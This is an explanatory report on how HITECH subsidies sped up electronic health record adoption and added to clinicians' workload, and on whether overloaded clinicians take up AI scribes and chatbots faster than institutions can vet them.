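# When Overloaded Workers Adopt AI Faster Than Institutions Can Vet It: Evidence from Electronic Health Records and AI Scribes

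## Electronic records, AI tools and the argument that links them

An electronic health record (EHR) is software that clinicians use to record a patient's care, order tests and drugs, and look up what colleagues have done. Most American hospitals and doctors' offices moved from paper to EHRs in the decade after 2009, when Congress funded the change. Since about 2023, the same workplaces have taken up tools built on generative AI, which composes new text from patterns in very large collections of writing. Some draft doctors' notes, and others answer medical questions. Hospitals bought many of these tools, but doctors also began using some on their own phones and accounts before anyone at the hospital had checked them. Several physicians and researchers see a repeat of what happened with EHRs. The comparison is part of an argument that overloaded clinicians adopt new tools too fast, and check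 them too little, for late safety testing to be good enough.

### What the HITECH Act paid for

*Electronic Health Records and Their Benefits*, a guide from ONC, the federal office for health information technology, describes an EHR as a digital version of the paper chart. The record holds diagnoses, medications, allergies, test results, scans, progress notes and billing information, and authorised staff at more than one organisation can use it. Older papers often use the term "electronic medical record", which strictly means the narrower system of a single practice.

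The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act was part of the 2009 economic recovery law. Its payment programmes opened in 2011, according to *Promoting Interoperability Programs*, a short history by the US health department (HHS). To be paid, a hospital or doctor had to use a certified EHR and report "meaningful use" of it, which the government defined with a list of required uses. A doctor could receive up to $44,000 over five years from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people.

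Penalties for hospitals followed on 1 October 2014, according to CMS's *2017 Medicare Electronic Health Record (EHR) Incentive Program Payment Adjustment for Hospitals* (2016), a fact sheet from the agency that runs Medicare. A hospital that failed to show meaningful use lost a quarter of that year's increase in its Medicare payment rate. The loss rose to half in 2016 and three-quarters from 2017. Hospitals had to qualify again every year by attestation, which meant declaring on a government website that they had met the requirements. CMS paid doctors incentives through 2016 and began cutting their fees on 1 January 2015.

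*The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals delivering health services*, a July 2026 study, reports that hospitals received $21.8 billion in total and office-based providers $16.2 billion. It also relays a common complaint that the meaningful use list counted processes such as data collection and message volume and became a "check the box" exercise. CEPR, a Washington think tank, goes too far in *Financialization through Health IT Part 1* when it says that neither HITECH nor the related health laws gave any guidelines for testing or monitoring the software, since buyers could rely on a federal certification programme. But ONC describes certification as covering a product's technological capability, functionality and security, and a product can pass on all three and still mislead a tired doctor on a busy ward.

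### Scribes, chatbots and question-answering tools

An AI scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Vendors also call it ambient documentation. KFF Health News' *Doctors Increasingly See AI Scribes in a Positive Light. But Hiccups Persist* describes visits in which the patient gives verbal permission and a phone records the conversation. The software drops the small talk and arranges the rest under headings such as history, examination and treatment plan. The doctor later reviews and signs the draft.

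*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes, step by step, how an AI scribe turns a conversation into a signed note. A microphone converts sound into an electrical signal, which the device measures thousands of times a second and stores as numbers. Speech-recognition software then works out which words most probably produced the signal, though more than one answer may fit when people mumble or talk over each other. Further processing estimates who said what. A language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, receives the transcript with instructions about the note's format and drafts the note by predicting likely text piece by piece. The clinician reads the draft, corrects it and signs it, and is responsible for every word from then on.

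Each stage works only from the output of the stage before, so an early mistake can affect every later stage. A finding that the doctor sees but never mentions cannot reach the note, so one Pennsylvania physician now describes her physical examinations aloud, she told KFF Health News. If the software confuses the speakers, it can record a doctor's question as a symptom that the patient reported. The language model can also add things, such as a referral to a neurologist that nobody proposed. Omissions are more common. They made up roughly three-quarters of all errors in a simulated test of five products that Kuhn cites, and a reader has little chance of noticing that a sentence is missing from a fluent note. Catching these errors therefore depends heavily on the final review. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, doubts that this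 review is reliable enough: "Humans stink at maintaining vigilance over time," he told KFF Health News.

A chatbot such as ChatGPT instead answers whatever the doctor types, and it was made for the general public. Medical question-answering tools look similar but draw on a chosen library. In *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, Bagla, Hanna and colleagues (2026) explain the technique, retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a trusted database and composes its answer from what it finds and what the model learned in training. ClinicalKey AI searches the books and journals of the publisher Elsevier and requires a subscription. OpenEvidence has agreements with the *New England Journal of Medicine* and other sources, and is free for verified American clinicians. Hospitalists, who care for patients admitted to hospital, told Bagla and colleagues that they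 used such tools for lists of possible diagnoses, treatment options and questions like the causes of a false-positive drug screen.

An uncorrected error by a scribe enters the patient's record, where the next doctor will read it, while an error by a question-answering tool affects a decision and may leave no trace. A scribe also works best when technicians connect it to the EHR, whereas a question-answering tool needs only a browser. But the tools' uses are starting to overlap. OpenEvidence also writes patient handouts and letters to insurers, and NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* warns that a user may, even by accident, instruct a scribe to produce something outside its intended purpose.

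### Three routes into the clinic

Employers often buy the tool. Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, provides a scribe to more than 25,000 of its clinicians. Wachter told KFF Health News that many health systems have relaxed their demand for a financial return on scribes because recruiting and keeping doctors costs so much. A purchase doesn't show that the employer tested the tool carefully. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) found in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* that hospitals with less robust evaluation of their predictive AI, the older kind that calculates risk scores, were more likely to be early adopters of generative AI. They suggest that a hospital's EHR vendor and budget drive adoption more than its ability to evaluate AI. The finding is a correlation from one national survey, but it is the opposite of what one would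 expect if hospitals adopted AI when they were ready to test it.

Sometimes the government pays, as it did for electronic records under HITECH. In Canada, the publicly funded Canada Health Infoway (2025) offered primary care clinicians up to 10,000 free one-year licences for AI scribes, after first selecting nine vendors. *AI Scribe Program* lists the selection criteria as vendor capabilities, privacy, cybersecurity, integration with medical records and clinical usability, but does not explicitly mention the accuracy of the notes.

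Workers may also start using AI tools without waiting for approval. Petersson, Irgang and colleagues (2026), in *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, analysed written answers that Swedish physicians gave in the winter of 2023–24, and found doctors using mainly ChatGPT, through personal accounts and private devices. Using an AI tool at work that the employer has not approved is usually called "shadow AI" in surveys, though "unapproved use" is a plainer term. The tools in the Swedish study lacked both the employer's approval and the conformity assessment that European law requires of software for diagnosis or treatment. Clinicians also used unapproved technology before AI. Rader and Brownstein (2026), in *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility*, recall that clinicians photographed wounds on their own phones and sent the pictures over messaging apps before hospitals had a secure way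 to share images.

### Who checks the tools

An institution vets a tool by checking its accuracy, safety, privacy and security before allowing or buying it. NHS England's guidance sets out a procedure for scribes. The supplier completes its own safety documents and registers the product with the medicines and devices regulator. The hospital or practice appoints a Clinical Safety Officer and prepares a safety case, a hazard log of what could go wrong (a note that omits critical information, for example) and a data protection assessment. It may run a pilot for up to four months, but all the other requirements still apply. Once the scribe is in use, the organisation must audit notes and collect performance data independently of the manufacturer.

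NHS England also keeps a national registry of suppliers. The suppliers certify themselves, and officials check only that the paperwork is complete, which leaves most of the real examination to the local organisation. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* tells staff to find out whether their employer has approved a scribe before they use it.

The American arrangements are looser. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) says it is unclear who should set the rules, validate the models and pay when something goes wrong. The Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, has tried to address this with the Coalition for Health AI, a group that includes clinicians and industry. They advise hospitals to set up governance committees, test each model on local patients and workflows before deployment, and watch for declining performance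 afterwards. In June 2026 the Joint Commission added an optional certificate that covers organisations, not individual products (Fierce Healthcare, *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*).

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that companies market for diagnosis or treatment, but much of what clinicians use day to day escapes that review. According to National Law Review's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* (2026), the agency's January 2026 guidance favours software that relies on ordinary clinical information, offers options and shows its reasoning to the clinician. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) gives an example close to documentation. The FDA may decline to enforce device rules against software that turns a radiologist's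 written findings into a draft summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation, provided that a clinician stays involved and the software does not analyse the image itself. The agency is relying on the same human review that Wachter distrusts.

A doctor who opens a chatbot on a private phone passes through none of this.

### The comparison with electronic records

Comparisons between AI and EHRs have become common. In *Comment on Chapters 1 and 2*, Adjerid recalls a conference on the economics of AI in health care where David Chan of Stanford asked whether research on the spread of EHRs had already answered many of the questions under discussion. Poon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) draw parallels with EHR adoption under HITECH. In the American Medical Association's *In the push for AI in health care, avoid EHR rollout mistakes*, past AMA president Jesse Ehrenfeld warns developers against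 repeating those mistakes.

These sources do not all identify the same mistake. *AI in healthcare risks repeating the mistakes that made EHRs a burden* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) reports on a book by S. Yin Ho, a former health IT executive, who blames the purposes that EHRs came to serve, above all billing. In *Hospitalists Are Already Using AI*, Maw, Pandita and Burden (2026) grant that EHRs improved standardisation and safety, but say they also brought systems that could not exchange data, wasted time, mental strain and some risks to patients. They argue that these harms stem largely from poor design and implementation, and less from the limits of the technology itself. Hospitals installed the software without enough training or redesign of the work around it.

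Maw and colleagues cite two randomised trials of AI. In one, from 2024, doctors who could use a language model diagnosed no better than doctors without it, although the model alone did better than the doctors. In the other, published in 2026, doctors were trained and followed a planned order of work, consulting the AI either first or second, and their accuracy improved markedly. They conclude that hospitals should train clinicians to question and interpret AI, study how each tool fits the local workflow, and keep evaluating it while it is in use.

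The trials give some support to the AI half of this argument, but the EHR half rests mostly on judgement. The commentary cites a 2016 study of clerical burden and burnout as evidence of the harms, but no study that separates the harms caused by the software from those caused by the way hospitals installed it. This distinction matters for when to test. If Maw and colleagues are right, testing the product alone before purchase would have missed much of the damage, because it arose from how the product interacted with a particular hospital's routines.

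The comparison also has a large weakness. The government pushed clinicians to adopt EHRs with payments and penalties, while clinicians bring in many AI tools themselves, looking for relief. Maw and colleagues call EHR adoption "system-led" and many current AI tools "clinician-initiated". The federal government is not paying American providers to adopt AI, as Perez (2026) notes in *AI, the healthcare industry's private-sector-led revolution*. Hospitals have still taken up generative AI faster than they took up EHRs in the subsidised years from 2011 to 2014, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*.

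Authorities have more control over the adoption of a technology when they promote it themselves. HITECH officials could attach conditions to each payment, and they knew who had adopted electronic records. When a doctor starts using an AI tool independently, there is no payment to attach conditions to, and management may not even know about it, as Petersson and colleagues note.

Both EHRs and AI scribes have spread through a mix of push and pull. According to figures Perez cites, 10% to 30% of office doctors in the United States and Canada already used EHRs consistently in 2008, before any HITECH money. Canada now pays for AI scribes, and American employers buy them for doctors who are eager to have them. The push for EHRs may also have created the pull toward AI scribes. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, a review from July 2026, counts EHRs and their paperwork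 among the best-established contributors to burnout, and identifies that burden as the problem AI vendors offer to solve.

### The argument in five steps

That last possibility is central to a longer argument that begins with the subsidies and ends with a recommendation about when to test AI. The parts of this argument do not all depend on one another. Even if the HITECH payments did not speed anything up, clinicians could still be overloaded, and overload could still drive them to AI, so each step needs its own evidence.

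1. Subsidies spread EHRs before anyone knew how safe they were. Researchers can test the first half by comparing the change over time among providers whom the payments reached with the change among providers whom they did not, a method called difference-in-differences. For the word "before", they need the dates of the safety tests as well.

2. EHRs added to workload pressure, meaning more required work than fits in the paid hours. The best test would time clinicians' work before and after the software arrived, with colleagues still on paper for comparison. It would also have to separate the software from the billing and reporting rules that came with it.

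3. Workload pressure speeds the uptake of unvetted AI. Stated reasons are weak evidence here. The Swedish doctors did mention saving work, but also curiosity and the wish for a second opinion, and the survey admitted only doctors who already used AI, so it cannot show whether overloaded doctors start sooner. For that, researchers need a measure of workload from before the tool appeared. Better still would be a jump in workload that had nothing to do with interest in AI, such as a colleague's sudden absence.

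4. Workload pressure also weakens the checking of what AI produces. Psychologists use the term automation bias for accepting a machine's output without enough checking, including when it is wrong. An experimenter can plant errors in draft notes, give some clinicians less time at random, and count the errors that each group misses. Whether the result holds in a real clinic, with real patients waiting, is harder to establish.

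5. Evaluation therefore has to come earlier in a tool's diffusion, its spread through a workforce. This is a recommendation, and it could fail even if every step above it is true. Its supporters have to show that testing before ordinary use (pre-deployment evaluation) would catch harms that measurement during ordinary use (post-deployment monitoring) would catch too late. They also have to show that the harm avoided is worth the months of relief that overloaded clinicians would lose while they waited.

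## How far subsidies sped up the adoption of electronic records

Electronic records would probably have spread through American medicine without the HITECH Act. In January 2009 the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expected near-universal adoption within 25 years even if Congress did nothing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act*, the budget office expected the law to bring adoption by 2019 to 70% of hospitals instead of 45%, and 90% of doctors instead of 65%. Congress was therefore paying mainly for faster adoption, and the first step of the argument depends on how much the law sped it up.

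### How the payments worked

A hospital's type determined which subsidies it could claim. According to the American Hospital Association (2016), general acute-care hospitals and critical access hospitals (which are small and mostly rural) could claim from both Medicare and Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes. Cancer and children's hospitals could claim only from Medicaid. Rehabilitation, long-term care and psychiatric hospitals got nothing. In *Hospitals Ineligible For Federal Meaningful-Use Incentives Have Dismally Low Rates Of Adoption*, Wolf, Harvell and Jha (2012) attribute such exclusions mainly to limited funds and doubts about whether these providers were ready for EHRs.

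CMS's *EHR Incentive Program for Medicare Hospitals* (2013) describes the Medicare payment as the product of three numbers. The first was $2 million, plus $200 for each discharge from the 1,150th to the 23,000th of the year. The second was roughly Medicare's share of the hospital's patient days, adjusted upward for charity care. The third was a "transition factor" that fell each year, from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25.

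In CMS's example, a hospital with 1,000 discharges and a Medicare share of 0.78 would receive $2 million × 0.78, or $1.56 million, in its first year. If nothing else changed, its four payments would total $3.9 million. A hospital could start as late as 2013 and still get all four. The hospital in the example would get a total of $2.34 million if it started in 2014 and $1.17 million if it started in 2015.

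Each year's penalty depended on whether a hospital had shown meaningful use two years earlier. According to CMS (2018), a hospital that first showed it in 2013 avoided the 2015 penalty, but had to show it again in 2015 to avoid the 2017 penalty. The first penalty was mild. In an example from CMS's *Payment Adjustments & Hardship Exceptions for Eligible Hospitals and CAHs* (2014), if Medicare's rates rose by 2% in 2015, a hospital that had failed to qualify got a 1.5% increase. But the penalties grew and had no end date, while Medicare's subsidy payments ended in 2016. For many hospitals, 2013 was therefore the practical deadline for collecting the full subsidy and avoiding the first penalty.

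The meaningful use requirements came in three stages of increasing difficulty, according to *Association of the Meaningful Use Electronic Health Record Incentive Program*. Stage 1 set clinicians 15 core objectives for recording and reporting information electronically. Stage 2 required more functions and encouraged clinicians to use the information to improve care. Wolf and colleagues matched a 2009 survey to 12 of the Stage 1 objectives for hospitals and estimated that 2.1% of acute-care hospitals could meet all 12. Yet 98% of eligible hospitals and 60% of eligible office-based providers eventually took part in the programme, according to *Reconsidering hospital EHR adoption at the dawn of HITECH* (Everson, Rubin and Friedman, 2020).

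### Hospitals with and without subsidies

The eligibility rules created a natural experiment, because the policy reached some hospitals and not others without a researcher arranging it. In a 2017 analysis, Julia Adler-Milstein of the University of Michigan and Ashish Jha of Harvard compared 4,268 eligible hospitals with 851 ineligible ones from 2008 to 2015, according to the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results*. Their data came from an annual survey that the American Hospital Association sends to hospital chief executives, according to AJMC's *HITECH Act Resulted in Significant Gains in EHR Adoption in Hospitals* (2017). The analysis covered 2008–10, before the incentives, and 2011–15, after they began, according to a trade-press summary, Healthcare Innovation's *Health Affairs* (2017).

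| Average yearly gain in EHR adoption (percentage points) | 2008–10 | 2011–15 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible hospitals | 3.2 | 14.2 | +11.0 |
| Ineligible hospitals | 0.1 | 3.3 | +3.2 |

Adoption also sped up at hospitals that were ineligible for the subsidies, by 3.2 percentage points a year. Adler-Milstein and Jha assumed that eligible hospitals would have sped up by the same amount without subsidies, so they subtracted it from the eligible hospitals' increase of 11.0 points a year. The difference is 7.9 points a year using unrounded figures, or 7.8 using the rounded figures given here.

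Adoption at eligible hospitals rose by about 71 percentage points over the five subsidised years. It would have risen by about 16 points had it continued at its earlier pace. Another 16 points match the acceleration at ineligible hospitals. Subtracting both leaves about 40 points, a little over half the total rise, as the estimated effect of the incentives.

The subtraction assumes that without the money, adoption would have sped up by the same number of percentage points in both groups. This is doubtful because the groups differed in several ways. Wolf and colleagues, including Jha, found that in 2009, 12% of acute-care hospitals had at least a basic EHR, compared with 6% of long-term, 4% of rehabilitation and 2% of psychiatric hospitals. Most long-term and rehabilitation hospitals were small, and at least two-thirds were run for profit, compared with 16% of acute-care hospitals. Ineligible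 hospitals were also much more likely to report no plans for electronic ordering. New technologies tend to spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. If acute-care hospitals were already close to the fast phase, the calculation overstates the effect of the subsidies, because some of the growth would have happened without them.

Other problems could make the estimate too low. Congress passed HITECH in February 2009, so much of the "before" period came after hospitals had learned that subsidies were coming. If some hospitals bought early in response, adoption in that period was faster than it would have been without the subsidies. Ineligible hospitals may also have adopted EHRs because the hospitals that sent them patients had done so, in which case the subsidies affected the comparison group as well.

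### Hospitals with large and small subsidies

One way to avoid the mismatch is to compare hospitals of the same kind that stood to gain different amounts. Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues did this in *Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals* (2014), using 854 general hospitals that did not belong to a chain. Every hospital's subsidy calculation began with the same $2 million, so the subsidy was much larger relative to a small hospital's budget. The expected first-year payment averaged 4.7% of operating costs and ranged from 0.2% to 21%.

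If the subsidies sped up adoption, it should have risen most after 2008 among the hospitals with the most to gain from them. Before the law, those hospitals were less likely than others to adopt, and that pattern was stable from 2006 to 2008. They began to catch up in 2009. A payment worth 1% of operating costs raised a hospital's chance of adopting in a given year by about 12%. For the average hospital, the whole subsidy raised that chance by about 70%, from a base of 9.6% a year, though the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to well over 100%.

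Adoption in this group rose from 48% in 2008 to 77% in 2011. Dranove and colleagues estimate that it would have reached 67% without the HITECH subsidies, which therefore accounted for ten of the 29 points. They extended the no-subsidy path beyond 2011 along an S-shaped curve, which reached 77% in 2013. The often-repeated figure that subsidies sped up adoption by two years comes from this projection, so it is at least as imprecise as the 67% estimate.

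The subsidy looks expensive by this estimate, because the government also paid every hospital that would have adopted anyway. Dranove and colleagues put the average payment at $6.2 million per adopting hospital. For each hospital that adopted because of HITECH, the government paid 7.7 adopters (77% divided by 10%), so each extra adoption cost about $48 million. An average-sized hospital could install and run a system for perhaps $10 million, though possibly much more. Using the $3.3 million average payment that Everson and colleagues cite for all participating hospitals, a broader group, would roughly halve the cost per extra adoption. Dranove and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the money was meant to change how hospitals used their systems.

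### Why the estimates differ

The two results differ by more than they appear to. By 2015, 83.8% of hospitals had a basic EHR, according to *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals*. By Adler-Milstein and Jha's estimate, the incentives accounted for 40 of those percentage points, so the figure would have been about 44% without them. At the unsubsidised pace of 6.3 points a year, hospitals would have reached 83.8% in about 2021. This projection assumes a constant rate, which is only a rough guide to how technology spreads. But to reach 83.8% by 2017, just two years late, unsubsidised hospitals would have had to gain 20 points a year, more than subsidised hospitals gained on average.

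Much of the gap comes from different definitions of adoption. Dranove and colleagues counted a hospital as an adopter from the year it signed a contract for electronic ordering or electronic doctors' notes. Researchers using the American Hospital Association survey usually require a "basic" EHR, meaning ten specified functions working in at least one unit. In 2008, nearly half of the independent hospitals had adopted by the first definition, compared with 9% of all hospitals by the second.

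Everson and colleagues reanalysed the 2008 survey and found a lot of progress that the 9% figure leaves out, because it counts only hospitals with all ten functions. The typical hospital already had six, and 28% had eight or nine. In a separate survey, 73% of hospitals said they had at least partly installed an EHR. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a hospital that adds its tenth function raises the adoption rate as much as one that gives up paper entirely. Everson and colleagues warn that relying on the 9% figure can lead people to overestimate what the incentives achieved.

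Dranove and colleagues' data end in 2011, just after the first payments went out and before the 2013 deadline and the penalties. The hospitals that had not yet adopted EHRs were presumably more reluctant, and a deadline might have had the most effect on them. The study's method also misses any influence that affected all hospitals equally, such as a general belief that EHRs would soon be unavoidable. Subsidies therefore probably sped up the adoption of working systems by more than two years but less than six.

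Together, the two studies make a good case that subsidies sped up adoption in hospitals, which is half of the argument's first step. Neither study covers doctors' offices, and neither measured whether clinicians used the software well or whether patients were harmed.

### What two more years could have tested

Dranove and colleagues doubted that the acceleration was worthwhile. Hospitals were still working out how to use the software to improve care and cut costs, so adopting it slightly earlier was "not obviously desirable". Adler-Milstein was more hopeful, telling her university that the money might not feel well spent in 2017 but would a decade later, as people improved the systems.

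How much testing can be done in two years depends on how quickly problems appear. Miake-Lye, Cogan and colleagues (2023), in *Transitioning from One Electronic Health Record to Another*, reviewed 40 publications on hospitals and clinics that replaced one EHR with another. They caution that moving from paper raises different problems, so the timings in their review are only a rough guide to that move.

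Many of the problems showed up within weeks or months. At one academic health system, reports of medication safety problems in children rose fivefold and returned to normal after three months. At another, warnings about drug interactions rose sixfold, and staff then halved them by adjusting the software. A glaucoma practice took six months to regain its former speed. At Intermountain, a large health system, emergency department waits lengthened and took up to a year to recover. Two years would have been enough to catch problems like these and fix many of them.

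Slower or rarer harms are harder to detect. New patient visits and laboratory orders at Intermountain fell at the changeover and had not recovered when the study ended. A comparison using Medicare data from 17 hospitals that switched found no link between switching and deaths, readmissions or adverse safety events, but with so few hospitals it could easily have missed a modest effect.

Someone had to measure what happened where the software was already running, ideally against similar places that didn't have it yet, because waiting alone would not have produced this evidence. Intermountain's researchers could make that comparison because the health system switched in phases. They tracked 41 measures monthly for six and a half years, comparing four hospitals and 39 clinics that had switched with two hospitals and ten clinics that had not yet done so.

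Congress could have arranged something similar by opening the payments in different regions in different years. Many hospitals already had electronic ordering or notes in 2008, so it wouldn't have had to start from nothing. Instead, all eligible hospitals faced the same Medicare calendar, and the only hospitals excluded were psychiatric, rehabilitation and long-term hospitals, which make a poor comparison. The uniform deadline made it harder to learn about safety, even from hospitals that would have bought the software at the same time without a subsidy.

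### What the deadlines did to the software

The timetable also affected what vendors built. In *The HITECH Era in Retrospect*, Halamka and Tripathi (2017), two veteran health IT specialists, credit the law with computerising American medicine faster than any comparable sector. But they say that vendors had to spend their development time on complex certification requirements, which left little for improving products in response to users. Quality measurement added data entry that made the systems harder to use, with little benefit. And because the rules counted secure e-mails, many organisations set up "dead letter boxes" to receive messages that didn't help patients.

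This is informed testimony, not a measurement of what vendors would have built otherwise. CMS's rules do show that the schedule was tight for some vendors. A hospital could ask to be excused from the penalty if its vendor failed to get certified, or if certification delays kept the hospital from meeting the requirements. CMS also eased the later timetable with a modified Stage 2 that served as a transition from 2015 to 2017, according to RevCycleIntelligence.

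Hurried buyers may also have favoured established sellers. *A problem of Epic proportion* (Abulibdeh, Crowson and colleagues, 2026) argues that the urgent deadlines rewarded vendors that already had the staff and experience to install large systems. The main beneficiary was Epic, whose share of acute-care hospital beds rose from 20.6% in 2012 to 46.5% in 2018 and 54.9% in 2024. Between 2012 and 2018, the usual index of market concentration, which adds up the squares of the companies' market shares, rose from 1,452 to more than 2,500, the level that American competition authorities then called "highly concentrated".

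HITECH is only one possible cause of Epic's growth. Epic won a $1.8 billion contract with Kaiser Permanente in 2003, before the law passed. Hospitals were also merging and wanted one system for all their sites, and they exchange records much more readily with hospitals that use the same vendor. Epic's defenders, whose case Abulibdeh and colleagues describe, point out that hospitals chose the company freely and rate it highly. There is no unsubsidised American market for comparison, so we don't know how much the law contributed.

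Switching EHR vendors is expensive for a hospital. Abulibdeh and colleagues put the cost of leaving Epic at hundreds of millions of dollars to more than $1 billion for a large health system, including licences, consultants, data conversion and the redesign of everyday work. Productivity also falls during the change. Bates and Ratwani (2023), in *Electronic Health Record Transitions*, call switching vendors "remarkably complicated" because the EHR holds a huge amount of data and connects to the laboratory, radiology and many other systems.

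Hospitals still switch EHR systems. Epic gained 176 hospitals in 2024, long after nearly every American hospital had an EHR, so most of these must have replaced an existing system. But a hospital that finds a safety problem in a system it has just installed will rarely replace it. It has to get the problem fixed, and after moving to a single outside vendor it may not be able to do that itself. Staff interviewed for *From “Local Control” to “Dependency”* said they had once been able to change their own systems quickly but now had to wait for the vendor's employees, even for safety changes.

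These costs make the order of testing and buying matter more than the two-year estimate alone suggests. A test result that arrives before the contract can change which system a hospital buys, or whether it buys one, but two years later the same result can usually change only the settings, the training and the vendor's list of repairs. The order matters less for an AI scribe on a one-year licence, like those that Canada offered. A clinic can drop the scribe far more cheaply than a hospital can replace its EHR, unless the clinic has reorganised its working day around it.

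## What electronic records did to workload and billing

An American doctor with eight hours of appointments spends almost six hours working in the EHR, some of it in the evening. That figure alone doesn't show that EHRs added to workload pressure, because doctors with paper charts also wrote notes, ordered tests and read letters. Payment rules, reporting duties and messages from patients also created work in the years when EHRs spread, and doctors did much of that work in the EHR.

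### Hours in the record

Researchers measure the time doctors spend on EHRs either by watching them work or by adding up the EHR's time stamps for each action. In 2016, Christine Sinsky and colleagues published the best-known direct observation study, which followed 57 doctors in four specialties. According to *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, the doctors spent 49.2% of their time on the EHR and desk work and 27.0% face to face with patients. They did another hour or two of computer work at night. The same review cites a study of emergency departments in which doctors spent 43% of their time entering data and made nearly 4,000 mouse clicks in a busy ten-hour shift.

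Time stamps cover far more doctors but record only what they do on screen. *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties* reports 5.8 hours of active EHR work for every eight hours of scheduled appointments. Writing notes took 2.3 hours, reading charts 1.1, and orders and messages 0.8 each. Anaesthesiologists spent 2.5 hours in total, while infectious disease specialists spent 8.4. Doctors did about two-fifths of the work outside clinic hours, and half of that was on days with no appointments. Some of those days may have been paid time for paperwork, so this work was not necessarily all unpaid overtime.

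Seeing fewer patients doesn't reduce EHR work in proportion. In *Changes In Primary Care Physicians' Electronic Health Record Patterns*, doctors who cut back had 32.6% fewer visits a year later than colleagues who had not, but their EHR time fell by only 21.2%. Their remaining patients were more complex, and they spent more time on messages per visit.

None of these studies has a comparison group using paper records, and there is little evidence from before and after the switch to EHRs. *Influence of Scribes on Patient-Physician Communication in Primary Care Encounters* cites some evidence that installing an EHR lengthens documentation, but says it is unclear whether the effect lasts. *Electronic Health Record Burnout in Surgery and Strategies to Improve Burnout* (Karwoski, Hricz et al., 2025), a review, reports that clinicians' efficiency drops sharply with their first EHR and often never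 returns to its old level. It also cites evidence that doctors' daily EHR use declines over the years as they get faster.

*After-Hours Use of the Electronic Health Record Among Medical and Surgical Specialists* followed 71 specialists at a hospital in Edmonton, Alberta, from the introduction of a new EHR system in 2019 until 2022. Their after-hours EHR time rose over the period, though one would expect it to fall if the burden came mainly from unfamiliarity with the system. But nobody had measured the same doctors' evening hours before the system arrived, and the pandemic began soon afterwards.

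### Longer notes, and why payment lengthens them

*Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) examined 2.7 million notes by 6,228 authors at Oregon Health & Science University and found that the median length rose from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018. To measure repetition, the researchers compared notes with the same author's previous note on the same patient and counted the words that recurred in exactly the same order. The median share of repeated text rose from 47.9% to 58.8%.

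The university had installed its EHR by 2006 and kept it throughout, so the move from paper cannot explain the growth. The way people used the software, or what others required of them, must have changed. By 2018 doctors and their staff typed 29% of the text. They copied 15%, and templates, which insert stock sentences and import items such as medication lists, supplied the other 56%. Notes with more templated or copied text were longer. Newer employees also wrote longer notes, for reasons that Rule and colleagues could not identify.

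Medicare's payment rules for office visits are one explanation for longer notes. Until 2021, the fee depended partly on how much of the patient's history and examination the note recorded. On paper, doctors had to write out each item, which kept notes short. With an electronic template, they could add a whole list of normal findings with one click. Because a missing item could lower the fee or fail an audit, notes grew even when the visits stayed the same. Everyone who later used a note then had to spend longer searching it for new information.

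Rule and colleagues found that notes for visits billed at the second-highest level were 28% longer than notes for visits one level down. That fits the explanation, but sicker patients also need longer notes, and an observational study cannot separate the two causes.

Other programmes create the same incentive. A payer cannot watch the care, so it pays for a record that the care took place. AMA's *Electronic health record (EHR) use research* describes studies of screening questions, such as those about tobacco, that staff ask repeatedly because performance measures depend on the answers. In another study it describes, clinicians attested in the EHR that they had reviewed a patient's problem and medication lists, but attestation was not significantly associated with shorter lists or fewer duplicates.

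If this account is right, the software may not account for any fixed share of the burden. Payment rules rewarded long notes before EHRs were common, and the software made them easy to produce.

### What happened when the billing rules changed

On 1 January 2021, CMS stopped using the recorded history and examination to set the fee for an office visit. Doctors kept the same software, so the change was a rare chance to see how much the old billing rule had added to documentation time. Large studies of Epic and Cerner users found only small reductions, according to *Primary Care Physician Perceptions of the Impact of CMS E/M Coding Changes*.

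Epic's own researchers reported a slightly larger drop in time per note, from 5.4 minutes in May 2020 to 4.8 minutes in April 2023 at 384 organisations, although the notes got longer, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How much clinician note-taking time dropped from '20 to '23*. With no comparison group, the 11% fall could also reflect better software or the end of the pandemic's worst disruption.

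The result counts against the view that this one rule accounted for most of the time doctors spent on notes in 2020. It is weaker evidence about how the burden arose. Hospitals had built templates around the old requirements, and doctors had trained on them, so repealing the rule would not immediately undo its effects. Doctors may also have felt relief that time stamps don't measure, or used the minutes they saved to write something more useful.

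### The same software in other countries

International comparisons hold the vendor constant while the payment system varies. In 2019, clinicians at 348 American health systems spent an average of 90 minutes a day working in Epic's software, compared with 59 minutes at 23 health systems in other countries. The difference persisted after adjustment for the organisations' size, type and number of patients. Neither average is scaled to eight hours of appointments, so both are much lower than the 5.8 hours above. Lance Downing and colleagues reported in 2018 that American notes were nearly four times as long as notes written abroad in the same software.

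About a third of American record time therefore seems to come from something other than the choice of vendor. Billing documentation is only part of that third, since notes accounted for ten of the 31 extra minutes, orders for almost 11 and messages for nearly eight. American clinicians received 34 messages a day, compared with 13 abroad. The foreign sample is small, and hospitals configure the same product differently, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of payment rules. It also doesn't show how the 59 minutes abroad compare with time spent on paper records.

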